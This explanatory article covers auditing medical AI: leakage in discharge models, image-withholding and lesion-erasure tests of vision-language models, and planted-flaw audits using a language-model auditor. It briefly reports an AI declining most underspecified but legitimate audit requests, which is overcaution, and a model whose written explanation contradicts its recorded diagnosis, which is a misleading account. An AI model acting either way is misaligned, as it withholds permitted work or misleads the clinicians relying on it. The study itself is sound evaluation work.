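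The time filter may also have contributed to the problem. According to one description in the study, the researchers kept notes from the day of surgery for patients who left the next day, but for everyone else they dropped notes from the day before discharge onward. Staff usually write "discharge tomorrow" on the day before discharge, so if later notes from the longer stays remained, the filter would have removed this phrase for those patients and kept it for patients who left the day after surgery. Elsewhere the study describes using only notes from the day of surgery, which would avoid the problem.

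The word list can catch only words that someone already suspected, and it removes legitimate planning language. A surgeon who writes "home tomorrow" has examined the patient and may be right. As with the 4 a.m. blood test, a model can reasonably use this judgment for some purposes, such as forecasting free beds, but not for telling the surgeon which patients are ready to leave.

The hospital may not need the notes. A boosted-tree model that used only coded data, mainly procedure codes and demographics, had an AUC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042. But a team would have to check when staff assigned those codes, since codes added after the stay would also be leakage.

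### Why a general-purpose model is harder to check

The discharge model had one task and one kind of input, and the researchers had access to its weights. A general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, has no fixed list of features because its input is whatever someone types or attaches. The same phrase can matter in one prompt and not in another. One hospital may use the same model to sort emergency patients, summarize notes and comment on scans, each with a prompt that staff can rewrite at any time.

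Token attribution is also slow for models that write out their answers. Delaunay (2026) estimates in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that explaining one short text with 512 altered copies takes such a model between 4 and 41 minutes on a single graphics card. The fastest models that return only probabilities take one to three seconds.

A more practical test is to change one thing in the input and count how many answers change. For *N* cases, the flip rate is

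*F* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ′)]

where *f* is the model with its prompt, *x*ᵢ is the original case, *x*ᵢ′ is the altered one, and the bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.

The flip rate needs a baseline, because language models often give different answers to the same input. In an invented example, a team uses a model to triage 200 patients. Running the same notes twice changes 6 answers. Adding a neutral sentence about the parking lot changes 8, and adding a sentence about a terrified family changes 30. About 22 of those 30 changes, or 11% of patients, are due to the alarming content rather than to randomness or a longer note. The team should also count how many patients moved to a more urgent category, because the flip rate includes changes in either direction.

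### Withholding the image

The simplest change is to remove an input that the task requires. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from medical journals. They picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Change to the answer options | With the image | Without the image |
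|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options taken from other questions | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 still did almost twice as well as guessing. The last row suggests that clues in the original answer options helped it. Irrelevant wrong options should make a question easier for anyone who understands it, and they did when GPT-5 had the image, but without the image its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The model may also have seen some of these published questions in training. The effect of reordering is less certain, because the drop from 37.7% to 32.0% is only ten questions.

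GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. It would rank last by accuracy, although refusing was the right response.

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned pairs of images and answers. But the model still followed the new image about half the time, and the researchers concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

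The result of removing an image depends on what the model is told. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six sets of questions without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and often described images they never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse. Removing the image without telling the model is therefore a better test of what happens when an upload fails.

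Models' high accuracy without images is partly due to how the questions are written. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MedQA-MM* that the correct option was sometimes noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options of 306 such questions to remove this clue lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Images can matter much more for real patient requests. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on online consultations in China, leading models scored between 23 and 35 without the patients' images and 14 to 20 points higher with them.

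Accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on images. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma-3-27B correctly answered 67.8% of 171 image questions from a Spanish medical exam with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. Across the two models in this test, the images changed 13–20% of the answers, but the changes for the better and for the worse canceled out.

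### Erasing the disease: models of late 2026

Newer models still often report disease after it has been erased from an image. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on October 31, 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Software erased the lesion from 219 images, including colonoscopy pictures, X-rays and brain scans, and filled the gap with plausible tissue. The models then answered a question such as "Is there a polyp?"

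They reported the erased lesion in 41% to 62% of cases. To check that the models were not merely reacting to an edited image, Gurram made a second version of each picture with the lesion intact and a patch of the same shape filled in elsewhere. The main measure compares the two versions:

*ESG* = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | other patch erased)

Here "refers" means the model passes the case to a clinician. A model that ignores the image scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, so they used the image, but far less than the task requires. Gurram also tried other prompts, worked examples, more reasoning and higher image resolution on three of the models, but those three still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions.

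The erasing did not always work. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images Gurram had edited still saw a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' apparent errors may be correct reports of what remained. The models reported disease in only 9% to 31% of unedited healthy images, so the wording of the question can't explain all their answers about the erased ones. The colonoscopy images are the best evidence because the physicians' readings suggested that the polyps had been erased successfully. The leading models still reported 45% of those polyps.

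### Changing who the patient is

A team can test whether a model relies on age, sex or race by changing that detail and keeping the rest of the case the same. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) varied the patient description and gave no other information about the case. The prompts asked for a diagnosis and referred to an attached image, but no image was attached. Vohra sent three models 12 patient descriptions and a version with no description, repeating each version 100 times for each of three kinds of image.

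When the prompt mentioned a "skin mole" and no patient details, Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose. When the prompt also said the patient was a 65-year-old white man, the model diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of 32-year-old Black patients from a chest X-ray that did not exist. For white men of the same age, its most common diagnosis was a collapsed lung. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave a diagnosis at all.

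Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so, as Vohra acknowledges, the test cannot show whether the models had learned a prejudice or the true frequencies. A small shift in probability might be reasonable when an image is present, but the frequency of a disease does not justify naming it when the image is missing.

The result also depended on one word. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4's results hardly changed. A team that tried only "skin lesion" would have concluded that Claude was safe.

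### An alarming sentence in a triage note

Emergency notes often contain alarming remarks that are irrelevant to how ill the patient is. In November 2026, Delaunay tested whether such remarks influence a new type of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. A program assembled 300 short emergency cases from templates, 100 at each of three levels of urgency. Each case contained one or two sentences that determined the right level, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the cases also contained an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that the family was extremely worried.

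The four models with at least 4 billion weights chose the right level in 97% to 100% of cases. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion, was right in 64%, mostly because it rated urgent patients as needing immediate care. Delaunay used token attribution to see which words the smallest model relied on. Depending on the method, 12% to 19% of the most influential words came from the alarming sentences, compared with about 25% expected by chance. About half came from the decisive clinical sentences, compared with a third expected by chance.

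The attribution results are somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, because they cover only cases that the model got right. They therefore leave out any patient whom the model misclassified because of an alarming sentence. They also come from the smallest model, and template sentences are easier to tell apart than the remarks in a real note. Running each case with and without the alarming sentence, as in the parking lot example, would test the sentence's influence directly.

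The same audit found that the smallest model changed its yes-or-no answer in 12% of cases across three datasets when the request included a second question about the case. A larger model from the same developer almost never changed its answer, but the largest of the five models, from another company, did so in 17% of the cases tested. A hospital that adds a second question to its prompt may therefore change the answers to the first.

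### Does the written reasoning show what the model relied on?

The medical tests of 2025 and 2026 give little support for reading a language model's written reasoning as a way to check which features it used. When Gu and colleagues read models' explanations, they found correct answers supported by features the image did not contain. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and their descriptions of missing ones. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outscored radiologists on new questions from the same collection and wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

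Even when a model is given an image, other information can change what it reports seeing. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with artificial photographs of patients. In the mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something harmless that resembled a sign of the disease the X-ray suggested. Given one photograph alone, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish. When the researchers added an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs, the model described thickened, discolored and excessively curved nails, which are signs of a rare syndrome that also causes such fluid.

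The share of harmless photographs in which the models invented a significant finding rose when they also had the X-ray:

| | Photograph alone | With mismatched X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

The increase for Gemini could be due to chance, and another language model did the scoring. When both images suggested the same disease, the X-ray helped the models find more of the real signs, so the influence of one image on another is not always a fault. But someone reading the answer about the nails would believe that the photograph independently supported the diagnosis, even though the X-ray had shaped the description.

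A written explanation can also contradict the answer it accompanies. In 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field would forward the diagnosis, even though an auditor reading just the explanation would count the response as a refusal.

Sometimes the reasoning mentions demographics, as when one of Claude's sarcoidosis diagnoses included the words "based on demographics and classic pattern". Such wording is a good reason to investigate, but its absence doesn't show that a model ignored the patient's race. None of these studies measured how often explanations mislead in ordinary clinical use, and most concern images, so explanations of purely written cases may be more reliable. A team can still use the reasoning to decide what to test. For example, if the reasoning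 cites a shadow in the left lung, the team can erase the shadow and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### One task, one prompt, one version

The additive pneumonia model's asthma curve is the same for every patient and every user. A global check of a language model can't be that general. It measures the model's average reliance on one kind of information across a set of cases from one task, using a particular prompt and model version. When any of these changes, the team has to repeat the check.

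Changing only the prompt can reverse the result of such a check. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the lesion in 200 skin images and asked the medical model MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis, which it gave in 88% of cases. When the prompt asked it to describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72%. The result can also depend on what else is in the record. *ModaLens* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B followed the written report when it had one and responded to the image only when it had no report. Even then it read the images poorly, so a changed answer shows that an input influenced the model but doesn't show that the model understood it.

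Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another. Gurram trained a small model to recognize when a lesion was missing, and it wrongly identified only 10% of erased lesions as present, far fewer than the leading models did. On X-rays from another collection, however, it detected none of 48 collapsed lungs. Its first stage of training had included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more examples, it detected 53 of 100 in new patients.

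A hospital can make the tests easier to repeat by keeping a fixed set of original and altered cases, along with the exact prompt, the settings and the model's version number. It also needs to know when the vendor replaces the model, which may happen without any change on the hospital's screens. Running the tests is cheap. Gurram paid $132 to run all nine leading models on the main set of 1,115 images. Preparing the cases is harder because a clinician has to check every edit.

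## Testing the check itself with planted flaws

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a flaw that was there. A team can measure this by planting known flaws in some copies of a model, leaving other copies alone, and giving them all to an auditor who does not know which are which. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the auditor finds. The team can measure false alarms, which are reports of flaws that do not exist, as either the share of sound models that draw such a report or the share of all reports that are wrong. The randomization test for saliency maps uses similar logic, since it deliberately damages a network to see whether the map changes.

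Let π be the share of models with a serious fault, *d* the detection rate and *a* the share of sound models that draw a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is faulty anyway is

π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and the audit wrongly flags one sound model in ten. If the audit detects 90% of serious faults, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 3%. At a detection rate of 30%, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 16%.

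### Sky, bamboo and a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of fault in image models. For one, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They confirmed that the network had learned the shortcut by showing it the backgrounds without animals, which it classified with 97% accuracy. The attribution methods they tested generally highlighted the background, correctly exposing the shortcut.

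In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw predictions and attribution maps for dog breeds and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each model. Across the three attribution methods tested, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected models with other planted faults, such as scrambled weights, more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, and predictions don't reveal a shortcut as long as it works.

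In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues then asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the reviewer does not already suspect. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays, from which a network estimates a child's stage of bone development. They added a mark (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class, such as children before puberty. They then added the mark to images that a model had not assigned to that class. They counted the model as relying on the mark if more than 85% of these images switched to the class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class.

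The researchers scored how similar two maps looked, from near 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

- **Tag present, faulty model.** The maps from four attribution methods matched the location of the tag fairly well (0.65 to 0.81). A reviewer who suspected the tag could have confirmed it.
- **Tag absent.** For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps were only weakly similar to a sound model's (0.35 to 0.39). The fault had therefore changed the maps, but a reviewer normally has no sound copy for comparison, and no map can point to a tag that is not in the picture.
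- **Tag present, sound model.** The maps still partly highlighted the tag (0.46 to 0.61), although the model ignored it. A bright tag on a map is therefore not proof of reliance.

The methods struggled to reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

A second group of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, then rated dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others unaware. The median ratings of the faulty model, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

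| What participants saw | Unaware of possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only participants who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores leaned toward rejecting the model. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, so using one to find a shortcut also requires already suspecting it. The participants were not clinicians and the images in this part were of dogs, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a radiologist would do with X-rays.

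*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts. It too compares explanations of faulty and sound models, so a high score shows that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but not that a reviewer with only the faulty model would notice it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 32 stroke models

An auditor that can run a model thousands of times can look for flaws without waiting for an image that reveals one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Using 25 features from the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995, they trained models to predict two outcomes within six months (death, and death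 or dependency). For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on later patients.

They then made three faulty copies of each model, one for each kind of flaw, which gave 24 faulty models and 32 in total. They planted each flaw by changing the log odds that the finished model returned. To reverse a risk factor, for example, they used

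*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − 2[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_ref)]

where *f* is the original model and *x*_ref is the same patient with the factor absent, or with the median age if the factor is age. If drowsiness raises a patient's log odds by 1, it lowers them by 1 in the faulty copy.

GPT-6 Astra could send invented patients to a model and run calculations on its predictions, but it saw no weights, patient records or outcomes. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions that took a median of 16 minutes. The prompt did not mention planted flaws. Before the first session, Liu and Yang found and fixed a problem in their tool, whose error messages exposed the code that added the flaw. Afterward they checked the logged tool calls and found no attempt to look inside a model whose weights were meant to stay hidden.

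For comparison, they wrote an ordinary program that searched for the same three kinds of flaw:

| Planted flaw | Example | Found by GPT-6 Astra | Found by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in one group | Women with partial loss of vision: log odds lowered by 1 | 24 of 24 audits | 8 of 8 models |
| Risk factor reversed | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 audits | 8 of 8 models |
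| Implausible step | Log odds rise by 1 when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 | 24 of 24 audits | 8 of 8 models |
| All | | 69 of 72 audits | 24 of 24 models |

The detection rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The interval is wide because the three audits of each model always gave the same result on whether the flaw was there, so the repeat audits added no information about the detection rate. For *n* audits, with *m* per model and a correlation of ρ between audits of the same model, the effective number of independent tests is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Here ρ is 1, so the 72 audits are equivalent to 72/(1 + 2 × 1) = 24 independent tests.

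The script had an unfair advantage because its writers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and devise its own search. But a hospital that already knows which flaws to look for can also write such a script, which will probably be cheaper and more predictable than a language model.

### The missed flaw and the easy ones

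All three missed detections came from one model, a logistic regression that predicted death. In this model, Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are. The disorder raised the predicted log odds of death by 0.29 in the original model and lowered them by 0.29 in the faulty one. The other reversed effects were larger, ranging from 0.44 to 1.75.

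The flaw's size may not fully explain why it was missed. It changed the log odds by 0.58 on average among patients with a visuospatial disorder. In one of the neural networks, reversing the effect of atrial fibrillation changed the log odds by 0.63 among affected patients, and GPT-6 Astra found that flaw every time. A single missed flaw is not enough to determine exactly where detection begins to fail.

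The experiment does show that an auditor can miss a flaw large enough to matter. A drop of 0.29 in log odds means 25% lower odds of death. In the pneumonia records, a history of asthma lowered the odds by about 20%, or 0.22 in log odds. The fault that made the pneumonia model dangerous was therefore smaller than any effect Liu and Yang reversed, including the one GPT-6 Astra missed. An auditor might look harder at asthma because it is a familiar danger in pneumonia, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would find the fault.

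Most of the planted flaws were much larger. Lowering a patient's log odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 8%. The flaws also changed predictions abruptly, for example at one exact blood pressure, which made them easy to locate by trying values on either side. Rarity mattered less than it would in case review. One reversal affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, but GPT-6 Astra found it in all three audits, helped by the size of the change and by being able to invent any number of unconscious patients.

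The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and every planted flaw was one of those kinds. The 96% therefore does not apply to faults the prompt did not name, such as leakage, which predictions alone cannot reveal.

### What long lists cost the reviewer

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems in its 96 audits, far more than the number of planted flaws. It listed an average of 10 for a faulty model and 17 for an unaltered one. The number depended mostly on the type of model, averaging 1.5 per audit for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines. Both tree-based types make predictions that change in steps, and 81% of the reported problems were about steps.

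Liu and Yang had fixed a check for these reports in advance. A step or a group's departure from its expected risk had to amount to at least 0.25 in log odds, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to lower the predicted risk on average. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failures into groups they had not planned beforehand:

| Result for the 1,089 checkable reports | Number | Share |
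|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Present only for some patients (at least 5%) | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

So most of the failed reports described something real but small. Whether they count as false alarms depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A report of a 0.1 step in a boosted-tree model is accurate, but it is seldom a reason to reject the model.

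Reports about the direction of an effect, the kind that would expose an asthma problem, were much less reliable. Of the 113 that Liu and Yang could check, 62 described something that was not in the model. Only 22 passed, and at least 21 of those described the planted reversals.

The order of the list helped in the faulty models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. But a reviewer does not know whether a model is faulty, and GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models. The first problem listed passed the check in only six audits and was not in the model at all in 11. The unaltered models learned from real records and may have real faults, but a hospital still can't treat the mere presence of a report as a warning. If GPT-6 Astra reports a problem in 88% of sound models and in every faulty one, a report raises the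 probability of a fault only from 20% to 22%.

Someone has to sort the reports, and if a data scientist needs ten minutes for each one (an invented figure), the average audit of an explainable boosting machine takes almost four hours to check. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test each report on the model before a person reads it. This test doesn't need patient outcomes, but its threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because a cutoff of 0.25 would also discard a report that a group's risk was too low by 0.2.

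### Are the surprises discoveries?

GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships in the unaltered models that were not standard medical knowledge. Liu and Yang merged the repeated audits, which left 601 of these relationships, and tested each one on patients who joined the trial from April 1995 onward. They counted a relationship as having "held" if it had the stated direction after adjustment for all 25 features and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

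They ran the same test on three other lists. One came from a regression scan, a simple program that searched the training data for the strongest candidates. Another contained the strongest interactions in the models, and the third paired features at random:

| Source | Relationships proposed | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
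| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% (34 of 103) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% (25 of 82) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% (2 of 17) |

The scan's 28% is not directly comparable with the 11%, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its best candidates. The last column gives a fairer comparison, and the two are about equal there. They also found mostly the same relationships. When Liu and Yang counted each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

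An unexpected relationship found in a model is therefore a hypothesis, and such hypotheses usually fail when tested on later patients. Some that failed may be real but too weak to detect in about 7,600 patients, although all 17 established risk factors passed the same test. GPT-6 Astra's estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold.

For a check of feature reliance, though, a surprising effect that doesn't hold in later patients still matters. The model uses it to calculate a patient's risk, even though it isn't a discovery about stroke. A large effect of this kind counts against the model more than a surprising effect that does hold.

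### Reading curves and reading weights

Earlier work gave language models a description of the clinical model instead of letting them query it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves of an additive pneumonia model as text, one at a time. GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk fell at very high creatinine levels and suggested aggressive treatment as a possible reason, much as human researchers later did for intensive care patients.

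GPT-4 described it as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. Its ranking of the six most surprising features did not include asthma. The older GPT-3.5 listed five "surprises" in a pneumonia model it had not been shown. The researchers did not test whether any of the patterns GPT-4 called surprising held in other patients.

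Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested how accurately GPT-4 reads a model's curves. It identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. In a small test with a planted flaw, they swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 described the altered curve correctly and called it counterintuitive, so it was not just repeating what it knew about the disaster.

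In November 2026, two groups tested whether access to a network's weights helps an auditor. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention under four written rules. They planted most of the flaws through the training data. For one flaw, every training case that broke the rule protecting the jaw also broke another rule, so a network could ignore the jaw and still pass every test drawn from the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 had only the rules and the weights as text and could not run code. It named the rule the network got wrong in 16 of 18 faulty networks.

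Claude did much worse with healthy networks. It cleared only two of the five without being forced to answer. When forced, it tentatively cleared a third and wrongly called a fourth faulty, but it never reached a verdict on the fifth. Limits on its output and interruptions by a safety filter explain part of this. Claude also didn't report a flaw that nobody had planted in four trial networks, which approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure. Comparing the networks' decisions with the written rules separated all the faulty networks from the healthy ones in under a second, but most clinical models have no exact rules to compare with.

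Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared reading weights with running queries. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a known relationship in some of them. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 audits, whether or not it could see the weights. Without the tool, it became unreliable on the larger networks. A vendor can therefore keep its weights secret and still allow a thorough audit.

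One of their planted flaws was more realistic than the later stroke flaws because the network learned it from bad records. The simulated hospital failed to record many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six audits where it had the tool, and raised one false alarm in six audits of a network trained on correct records.

In the same study, the number of false alarms depended heavily on how they were defined. In 21 audits of networks with no planted relationship, GPT-6 Astra never reported a strong effect where one could have been planted. But in each audit it also listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships, which were small irregularities that the networks had picked up in training. Counting these as false alarms would have given three to eight per audit instead of zero.

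The wording of the instructions also affected whether the auditor attempted the task. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tool, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, on the grounds that the task was not fully defined. When a paragraph told it to choose a sensible definition and continue, it declined none of 24. A detection rate therefore describes the combination of an auditor, its instructions and its tools.

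### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can run a planted-flaw test even on a product it cannot open, because it can alter the predictions after the model returns them:

1. **Choose the flaws.** Clinicians name the faults they fear and the smallest size that would change a decision. For the pneumonia model, that would include a drop in risk for asthma of about 0.2 in log odds.
2. **Plant each flaw at several sizes.** Some copies should split the effect between related features, such as asthma and inhaler use, since real faults often spread this way. A developer who can retrain the model should also plant flaws in the training data.
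3. **Confirm that each flaw is there.** The team changes the feature in a set of records and measures how far the predictions move.
4. **Hide the key.** Someone outside the audit mixes the faulty copies with unaltered ones, gives them random names, and writes down what will count as finding each flaw.
5. **Audit blind.** The auditor, whether a person, a script or a language model, uses the same instructions, tools and time as in a real audit. The instructions should leave out at least one of the planted kinds of flaw.
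6. **Check every report on the model.** The team counts the reports that describe nothing real and, separately, those too small to matter.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Drop in log odds | Reduction in odds | Flaws planted | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 10 | 10 |

The smallest flaw the audit found was 0.1, but it found only one of the ten flaws of that size, by luck. The hospital should report both that size and the smallest size the audit found reliably, which here is 0.4. If the same audit finds nothing wrong with the real model, a reversed effect of 0.8 is unlikely, but an asthma effect of 0.2 is still quite possible. Finding all ten flaws of a given size is still consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%, so a hospital that needs more certainty has to plant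 more flaws.

A hospital's report should also include the planted flaws the audit missed and any faults it reported in the unaltered copies of the model. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ask researchers who study the inside of neural networks to publish negative cases and to run their methods on models that contain nothing to find.

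## Deciding whether to review cases, repair, restrict or withdraw

When a model fails an expectation, the team has four options. It can use the model anyway and rely on clinicians to review individual predictions. It can also repair the model and check it again, restrict it to patients and decisions that the fault does not affect, or withdraw it for all patients. The team can combine these options, such as by restricting the model immediately and repairing it over the following months.

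Seven questions help to separate the options:

| Question | How to answer it | What the answer favors |
|---|---|---|
| Does the suspect feature drive many predictions or an identifiable few? | Change only that feature and count how many recommendations change | Restriction, if staff can pick out the affected patients |
| Does performance survive when the feature is neutralized? | Retrain without it, or test on patients among whom it no longer predicts the outcome | Repair if it survives, withdrawal if it collapses |
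| Will the feature behave the same way at the site of use? | Compare how the sites record it, and test on local patients | Restriction to suitable sites if it will not |
| Would acting on the predictions change the care that created the pattern? | Ask clinicians and data staff what produces the pattern | A different use, repair or withdrawal if it would |
| Can the team verify a repair? | Repeat the whole check, including related features | Repair if it can |
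| Can reviewers see independent evidence of an error? | List what they know at that moment and the model does not | Case review if they can |
| How grave is the harm? | Compare the likely outcomes with those of the best alternative | Stronger proof of safety, the graver the harm |

The question about care can rule out a use even if all the other answers are favorable. The asthma pattern was accurate, affected an identifiable group and would have appeared at any hospital, but sending patients with asthma home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive.

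Case review is enough when the model has met its requirements and a reviewer can recognize its remaining errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, warns that nominal human oversight is insufficient if clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to examine outputs or receive too many recommendations. The trials of clinicians given wrong advice suggest that difficulty detecting errors is common.

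### Conditions for withdrawal

Suppose a fault affects a share *q* of patients. Compared with the best alternative, the model does an average harm *h* to each of them and brings an average benefit *b* to everyone else. Using it for all patients does more harm than good if

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*b*, that is, if *q* > *b*/(*b* + *h*)

If the harm to an affected patient is nine times the benefit to another patient, the model does net harm once the fault affects more than 10% of patients. But if staff can recognize the affected patients and leave them out, the benefit (1 − *q*)*b* remains and the harm disappears. Withdrawal is therefore justified only when the less drastic options fail too, which gives four conditions:

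1. Used as it is, the model would do more harm than the best alternative, or it breaks a requirement that clinicians are unwilling to trade against average benefit.
2. Staff cannot reliably identify the affected patients, or leaving them out would make the model useless.
3. No available repair passes a new check.
4. Reviewers cannot see independent evidence of an error in time to prevent the harm.

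Published guidance supports parts of this list. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises institutions to define, before deployment, which failures are unacceptable and when not to use the system. The condition about reviewers follows from the warning about nominal oversight. The condition about repair reflects the reasoning of the Pittsburgh team, which could have fixed the asthma fault in its neural network but had no way to find the others. The inequality, the condition about identifying patients and the rule that all four conditions must hold are inferences, not an established standard.

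### An invented example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 pneumonia patients a year, 1,000 of whom have asthma, and uses a neural network to decide which patients can go home. Among the 9,000 patients without asthma, the network prevents 12 serious complications a year that doctors using a simple published score would not. But it sends home 60 patients with asthma whom the doctors would have admitted, and nine of them have a complication that hospital care would have prevented.

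The check shows that the asthma entry lowers the predicted log odds of death by 0.2. Setting the entry to "no" for everyone barely changes the AUC, from 0.850 to 0.848. When the team retrains the network without the entry, however, inhaler prescriptions take over two thirds of the effect. Reviewers know who has asthma, but a patient who looks well on arrival gives them little sign of what will happen at home. Suppose they stop a third of the harmful discharges:

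| Option | Complications prevented | Complications caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as it is | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Case review | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Delete the asthma entry and retrain | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Restrict to patients without asthma | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

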